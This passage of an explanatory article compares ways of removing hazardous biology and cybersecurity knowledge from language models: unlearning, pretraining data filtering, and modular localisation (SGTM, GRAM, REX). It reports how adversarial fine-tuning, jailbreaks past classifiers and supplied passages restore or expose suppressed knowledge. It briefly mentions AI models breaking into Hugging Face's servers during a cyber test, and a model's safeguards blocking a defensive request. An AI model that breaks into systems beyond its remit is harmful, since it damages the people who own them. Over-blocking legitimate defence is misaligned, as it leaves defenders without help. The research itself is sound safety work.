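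86 × 2/3 ≈ 57 without classifiers

5 × 2/3 ≈ 3 with them.

A developer with only refusal training might accept the damage that unlearning would do to the model's knowledge of ordinary virology, but reject the same damage once it had good classifiers.

This calculation assumes that unlearning would stop the same share of attacks whether or not classifiers have already filtered them. It might stop a smaller share of those that get past the classifiers, because someone skilled enough to beat them may also be good at drawing out hidden knowledge, or a larger share, because disguising an answer can fool a classifier but doesn't restore knowledge the model has lost. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier worked better together than two separate classifiers, since their mistakes overlapped less. Unlearning could complement classifiers in a similar way, but no developer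 has published a test of it behind production classifiers.

Even a 3% success rate for attacks could matter a great deal if one success might lead to mass deaths. A jailbreak can also be expensive for the company, as it was for Anthropic when its flagship model went offline. Anthropic then had a commercial reason to want another barrier, but the fix it announced was a better classifier.

Unlearning is probably easiest to justify as an extra layer when it removes only a few dangerous protocols, because a developer could still serve every customer from one set of weights and leave everything else to the classifiers.

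### What developers have said about their reasons

Two developers have explained why they added classifiers to refusal training. Sharma and colleagues wanted a defence that could resist universal jailbreaks, run at a reasonable cost, adapt to new threats and avoid frustrating legitimate users. Kramár and colleagues considered refusal training too easy to defeat on its own, but having a comparably capable model check every exchange could double the cost, so they turned to probes. These reasons explain why the companies chose one kind of monitoring over another, but not why either left out unlearning.

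Anthropic comes closest to an explanation in its post on dual-use knowledge. In the experiments described there, an unlearning technique applied after training only suppressed the knowledge, and a small amount of fine-tuning restored it. Anthropic presents this as a research finding, not as the reason for a product decision. It also says that controlling what a model knows would be a more robust protection than current safeguards, so it isn't claiming that classifiers are better in principle.

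The companies make use of quick updates, adjustable thresholds and shared weights, and these advantages would presumably count against unlearning in any comparison. But a company that would happily use unlearning if it worked would act much the same way today, because it would still need a safeguard it could rely on now.

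## Why do developers who want knowledge removed look to pretraining instead?

Retraining restores suppressed knowledge more easily than it teaches a model something it never learned. Four studies have directly compared unlearning with methods applied during pretraining, and in all four the unlearned models regained the knowledge more easily. The models treated during pretraining needed from about one and a half times to more than ten times as much retraining. Anthropic employees or research fellows worked on three of the four studies, so the public evidence of flagship developers' interest in these methods mostly concerns Anthropic.

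### What an attacker would have to supply

Most unlearned facts are still in the weights, so an attacker can recover them without already knowing what they are, as Deeb and Roger did. If a model never saw the facts in pretraining, the attacker has to find texts that contain them and train the model until it learns them.

If this explanation is right, a model trained on filtered data should need much more hazardous text than an unlearned model to reach the same score. Harmless text shouldn't restore anything, because the model has no hidden knowledge to uncover.

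O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested both predictions in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, and removed documents related to biological threats from some of the training sets. They used a language model to list suspicious terms from WMDP's biology papers. The strict filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, which was about 8% of the pretraining documents. In the last stage of training, a milder version used a small classifier to keep harmless documents that the strict filter would have removed. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

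The researchers then attacked the filtered models with adversarial fine-tuning, training them on WMDP's biology papers for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. They did the same to unfiltered models protected by circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations when it processes the target subject. Che and colleagues had tested this method under the name Representation Rerouting. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best post-training defences.

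As predicted, circuit breaking also quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the models on harmless Wikipedia articles, while the filtered models' scores on biological threats didn't change. This is good evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge and that circuit breaking had only suppressed it in the others.

The study didn't include RMU. Before any fine-tuning, circuit breaking lowered multiple-choice scores more than filtering did. The filtered models scored at chance only when the researchers compared the probabilities the models assigned to the full answers, instead of asking them to pick a letter.

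O'Brien and colleagues also concede that 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms, since anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They expect collecting good training texts to be harder. That seems plausible for unpublished laboratory know-how, but it is less reassuring for knowledge in the scientific literature, where they got the texts for their own attack.

### Filtering words instead of documents

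A document filter has to keep or discard a whole text, even if only one paragraph is hazardous. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, label individual tokens instead. Their classifier can use the words on both sides of each token to distinguish a biological virus from a computer virus. In the strictest version, they replace each unwanted token with a neutral marker and don't train the model to predict the marker.

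In one study, researchers used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of biology. When they removed individual tokens from the training data, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computation. Removing tokens slightly reduced the model's knowledge of biology but had no noticeable effect on its knowledge of subjects further from medicine.

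Document filtering was only somewhat harder to reverse than RMU. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each of the largest models on medical papers until it predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model did. This took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering.

That is far below the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*, perhaps partly because the filters differed in strictness. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much, whereas Rathi and Radford set their classifier to balance missed documents against false alarms. The studies also covered different subjects and used different unlearning methods and measures of recovery. So filtering isn't always much more durable than unlearning, and its durability depends heavily on what gets through.

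A model that knows nothing about a hazard might also be bad at recognising when to refuse. Rathi and Radford found that this depended on how the training data was filtered. After the same refusal training, the model trained with individual tokens removed refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones. The model trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

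### Confining knowledge so that it can be deleted

Filtering depends on accurate labels, and it gives the developer only one version of the model. Knowledge localisation is meant to solve both problems by confining what the model learns about the hazardous subject to a small set of marked parameters, which the developer can delete later.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, call their version Selective Gradient Masking, or SGTM. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to confine its knowledge of biology. The method works as follows:

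1. **Reserve some parameters.** Before training, the researchers set aside a small part of each layer for biology. Here it was 64 of 4,096 neurons and one of 32 attention heads, the components that relate words to one another.
2. **Train on biology.** The whole model predicts the next token, but only the reserved part learns from its errors.
3. **Train on text that is clearly about something else.** The researchers switch the reserved part off, so the rest of the model learns to work without it.
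4. **Train on everything unsorted.** The whole model predicts and learns as usual.
5. **Delete.** After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero.

They then retrained the model on an equal mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology text as well as an ordinary model. They did the same with two filtered models and one model unlearned with RMU.

| Method | Steps to recover | Biology tokens used |
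|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

The original training text contained about 137 million tokens of biology. The SGTM model therefore needed about two-thirds of that amount, which suggests it was learning the subject again. The RMU model needed about a tenth of the original amount.

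SGTM slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 6%, and some of the model's resistance to retraining may come from it being slightly weaker overall. In the later stages of retraining, it recovered the removed knowledge at about the same rate as a filtered model of equal general ability.

SGTM's main attraction is how it handles labelling mistakes. Shilov and colleagues report that when the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of the hazardous material, only 44% of what it flags is hazardous. If a developer loosens such a filter to keep more harmless texts, more hazardous ones get through too, and a model trained on the filtered data learns from them in full.

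With localisation, once the reserved part of the model has specialised in biology, unlabelled biology text mostly changes that part too, so it learns much of what the labels miss. In a smaller experiment on removing Spanish from a bilingual model, Shilov and colleagues left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model knew roughly as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount.

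### GRAM's removable modules

Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules, or GRAM, extends this idea to several subjects at once. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, developed it at the company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic. They add a few extra neurons to each layer for every dual-use subject and call each group a module. If h is the input to such a layer, its output is

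core(h) + m₁ × module₁(h) + m₂ × module₂(h) + m₃ × module₃(h) + m₄ × module₄(h)

where each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. With four modules, one training run produces 2⁴ = 16 possible configurations. Filtering would need 16 separate runs to do the same.

When the model trains on virology text, it predicts using both its general weights and the virology module. In Anthropic's plain-language account, only the module learns from this text, but in the actual experiment the general weights also learned from about half of the batches of dual-use text. Freezing the general weights more often isolates a subject better but can leave the full model worse at it.

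The four subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code, represented by Lisp, a relatively rare programming language. The researchers trained a model with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens for each subject. Deleting a module removed the model's knowledge of its subject about as well as leaving that subject's data out of training, with almost no effect on general performance.

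Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with MaxEnt, an unlearning method that makes a finished model's predictions more uncertain on the material to be forgotten. Both lowered performance on the unwanted subjects. When they fine-tuned the models on those subjects, most of MaxEnt's effect disappeared, while GRAM held up about as well as filtering. But they used only about half a million tokens for each subject, roughly 1/600 as many as the longest attack in *Deep Ignorance*. The test shows that GRAM protects better than a weak unlearning method, but it doesn't show that GRAM would stop a determined attacker.

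The researchers also trained a model on filtered data and then added a small, detachable adapter for each subject. In the main test this worked about as well as GRAM, so a developer who filters data doesn't necessarily have to train a separate flagship for each group of customers. GRAM did better when several subjects were switched on together, and also when half of the training data had no labels.

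To measure that, Roland and colleagues used a "compute ratio", which compares a model with an ordinary one trained on all the data:

compute ratio = training the ordinary model needs to match this model's score ÷ the ordinary model's full training

With half of the labels missing, GRAM's model predicted text on deleted subjects as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for both filtering and adapters. GRAM's model still retained some knowledge of those subjects, although part of its performance reflected general skill with language.

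The researchers repeated the experiment at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The gap between models with and without a subject grew with size, which is encouraging for larger models. But Roland and colleagues note that, in absolute terms, the larger models were still better at the deleted subjects than the smaller ones. A developer deciding whether a flagship is safe to release would care about the absolute level, since the danger depends on what the model can do.

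Anthropic says GRAM "has not been applied to any of the production models at Anthropic" and that "we're not sure it ever will be". It describes the results as preliminary and doesn't give a specific reason for the doubt. The researchers suggest one in their paper, warning that using GRAM in production would take significant effort and add complexity that frontier developers may prefer to avoid.

### Moving knowledge in a finished model

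SGTM and GRAM require a developer to choose the hazardous subjects before an expensive training run. If the choice or the labels are wrong, the developer may not find out until the run is over. Casper and colleagues raise the same problem for filtering, where fixing a mistake can mean retraining from scratch.

In October 2026, Jin and colleagues tried to get some of the benefits of intervening in pretraining without training a new model. Their method, REX, works on finished mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few small networks called experts. They added eight new experts to every layer, copied from those used most for hazardous text relative to ordinary text. They then trained the new experts only on hazardous text and the original ones only on general text, and trained the router to send each kind of text to its own experts. Afterward, they deleted the new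 experts and applied a light round of RMU to remove remaining hazardous knowledge.

The table compares REX with RMU after the same fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of general instructions. The last two columns show how much of the original reduction in WMDP scores remained.

| Model | Subject | Original score | After REX | After REX and fine-tuning | Reduction kept by REX | Reduction kept by RMU |
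|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Biology | 83.2 | 32.4 | 42.8 | 80% | 13% |
| Intern-S2 | Biology | 83.4 | 29.6 | 55.0 | 53% | 3% |
| Gemma 4 | Biology | 78.9 | 33.6 | 41.3 | 83% | 36% |
| Qwen3.5 | Cybersecurity | 57.6 | 28.2 | 27.3 | All | 56% |
| Intern-S2 | Cybersecurity | 58.9 | 26.3 | 29.8 | 89% | 33% |
| Gemma 4 | Cybersecurity | 50.8 | 29.4 | 34.0 | 79% | 63% |

These are the largest models in any of the localisation studies, and the results are much better than RMU's. But Jin and colleagues put the new experts back before fine-tuning and deleted them again afterwards, so that the experts could absorb any hazardous knowledge that returned. This is a sensible way for a developer to finish its own model. An attacker who downloads the public version wouldn't have those experts, and would fine-tune on hazardous texts instead of general instructions.

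REX also relies on ordinary unlearning. On Intern-S2, deleting the new experts lowered the biology score from 79.4% to 64.3%, and the RMU clean-up then lowered it to 29.6%. More than two-thirds of the total drop came from RMU, which is easy to reverse, and that may be why this model regained the most after fine-tuning.

The losses in neighbouring subjects also persist. Removing biology from Qwen3.5 lowered its overall MMLU score from 82.4% to 77.2%. Across the three models, ten biology and health subjects accounted for 57% to 75% of the decline, although they make up only 15% of the questions.

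### What a user can put back

A filtered model can still use hazardous knowledge that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on 1,000 questions about biological threats when each question came with the abstract of a scientific paper containing the answer. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to have the same weakness, and there is no obvious reason why GRAM would avoid it.

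When the researchers applied circuit breaking to a filtered model, the model failed to answer even when given the right passage. The two methods worked better together than either did alone, because filtering made the knowledge hard to restore and circuit breaking made it hard to use when supplied. No combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the passage.

Flagship models can often find such passages by searching the web, though published papers probably leave out some of the practical details needed to make a protocol work.

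An equally serious problem is that some dual-use abilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly, as Anthropic acknowledges. For example, deleting a model's cybersecurity module leaves its knowledge of programming, just as unlearning does.

The experiments can't show how often a strong model would work out an attack from the knowledge that remains. The largest GRAM model has five billion parameters, and the researchers scored it on predicting the next token, not on carrying out tasks. How well a model predicts virology papers may not reflect how much it could help someone with a step in the laboratory. Roland and colleagues also don't know how to train a GRAM model to follow instructions without weakening the separation between its modules.

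### The case for open-weight flagships

Pretraining methods are most useful to developers that publish their weights, because users can remove classifiers and developers can't recall a published model. With GRAM, a company could keep the full model for itself and publish a version without the modules for virology and cyberattacks.

In July 2026, US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wrote in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026) that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". According to AE Studio's newsletter *GRAM momentum edition*, he also described GRAM as a promising way to make open-weight models safer. AE Studio co-developed GRAM, so it has an obvious interest in this claim.

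The Free Press Journal's *'Anthropic Has Never Advocated For A Ban On Open-Weights Models'* reports that Amodei supported controls on advanced chips, action against large-scale copying of models through distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models before release. Mandatory tests could give open-weight developers a reason to remove hazardous knowledge, if the testers also tried to restore it by fine-tuning.

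But removing the knowledge would also hurt defenders. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test of the models' cyber abilities. When Hugging Face asked a commercial model for help responding, the model's safeguards blocked the request, and the company turned to the open-weight GLM 5.2, according to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*. GLM 5.2 would probably have been much less useful without its cybersecurity knowledge.

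Amodei thinks the balance between attack and defence is different in biology. He worries that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while building defences would take years. If he is right, an open-weight developer has a stronger case for removing virology knowledge than cybersecurity knowledge.

### Has pretraining replaced unlearning?

Several developers already disclose some filtering of pretraining data. Shilov and colleagues cite documents from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Google, and Rathi and Radford say that most frontier labs do at least basic filtering for safety. Casper and colleagues say that blocking data from known risky sources is common but not standardised, and that model cards often omit how much data the developer filtered. They also cite a study that found filtering ineffective for gpt-oss.

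For researchers who want removal to last, pretraining methods now look more promising than unlearning alone. Unlearning is still useful, since the best results in *Deep Ignorance* came from combining filtering with circuit breaking, and REX uses RMU. It is also the cheaper way to respond to a hazard that a developer discovers after training.

Developers had rarely used unlearning in production models, so pretraining methods had little of it to replace. Developers filter training data, but GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5 still outscore expert virologists on a test of laboratory problems, so any filtering of their data didn't remove virology as a whole. No developer has reported using SGTM, GRAM or REX in a flagship model.
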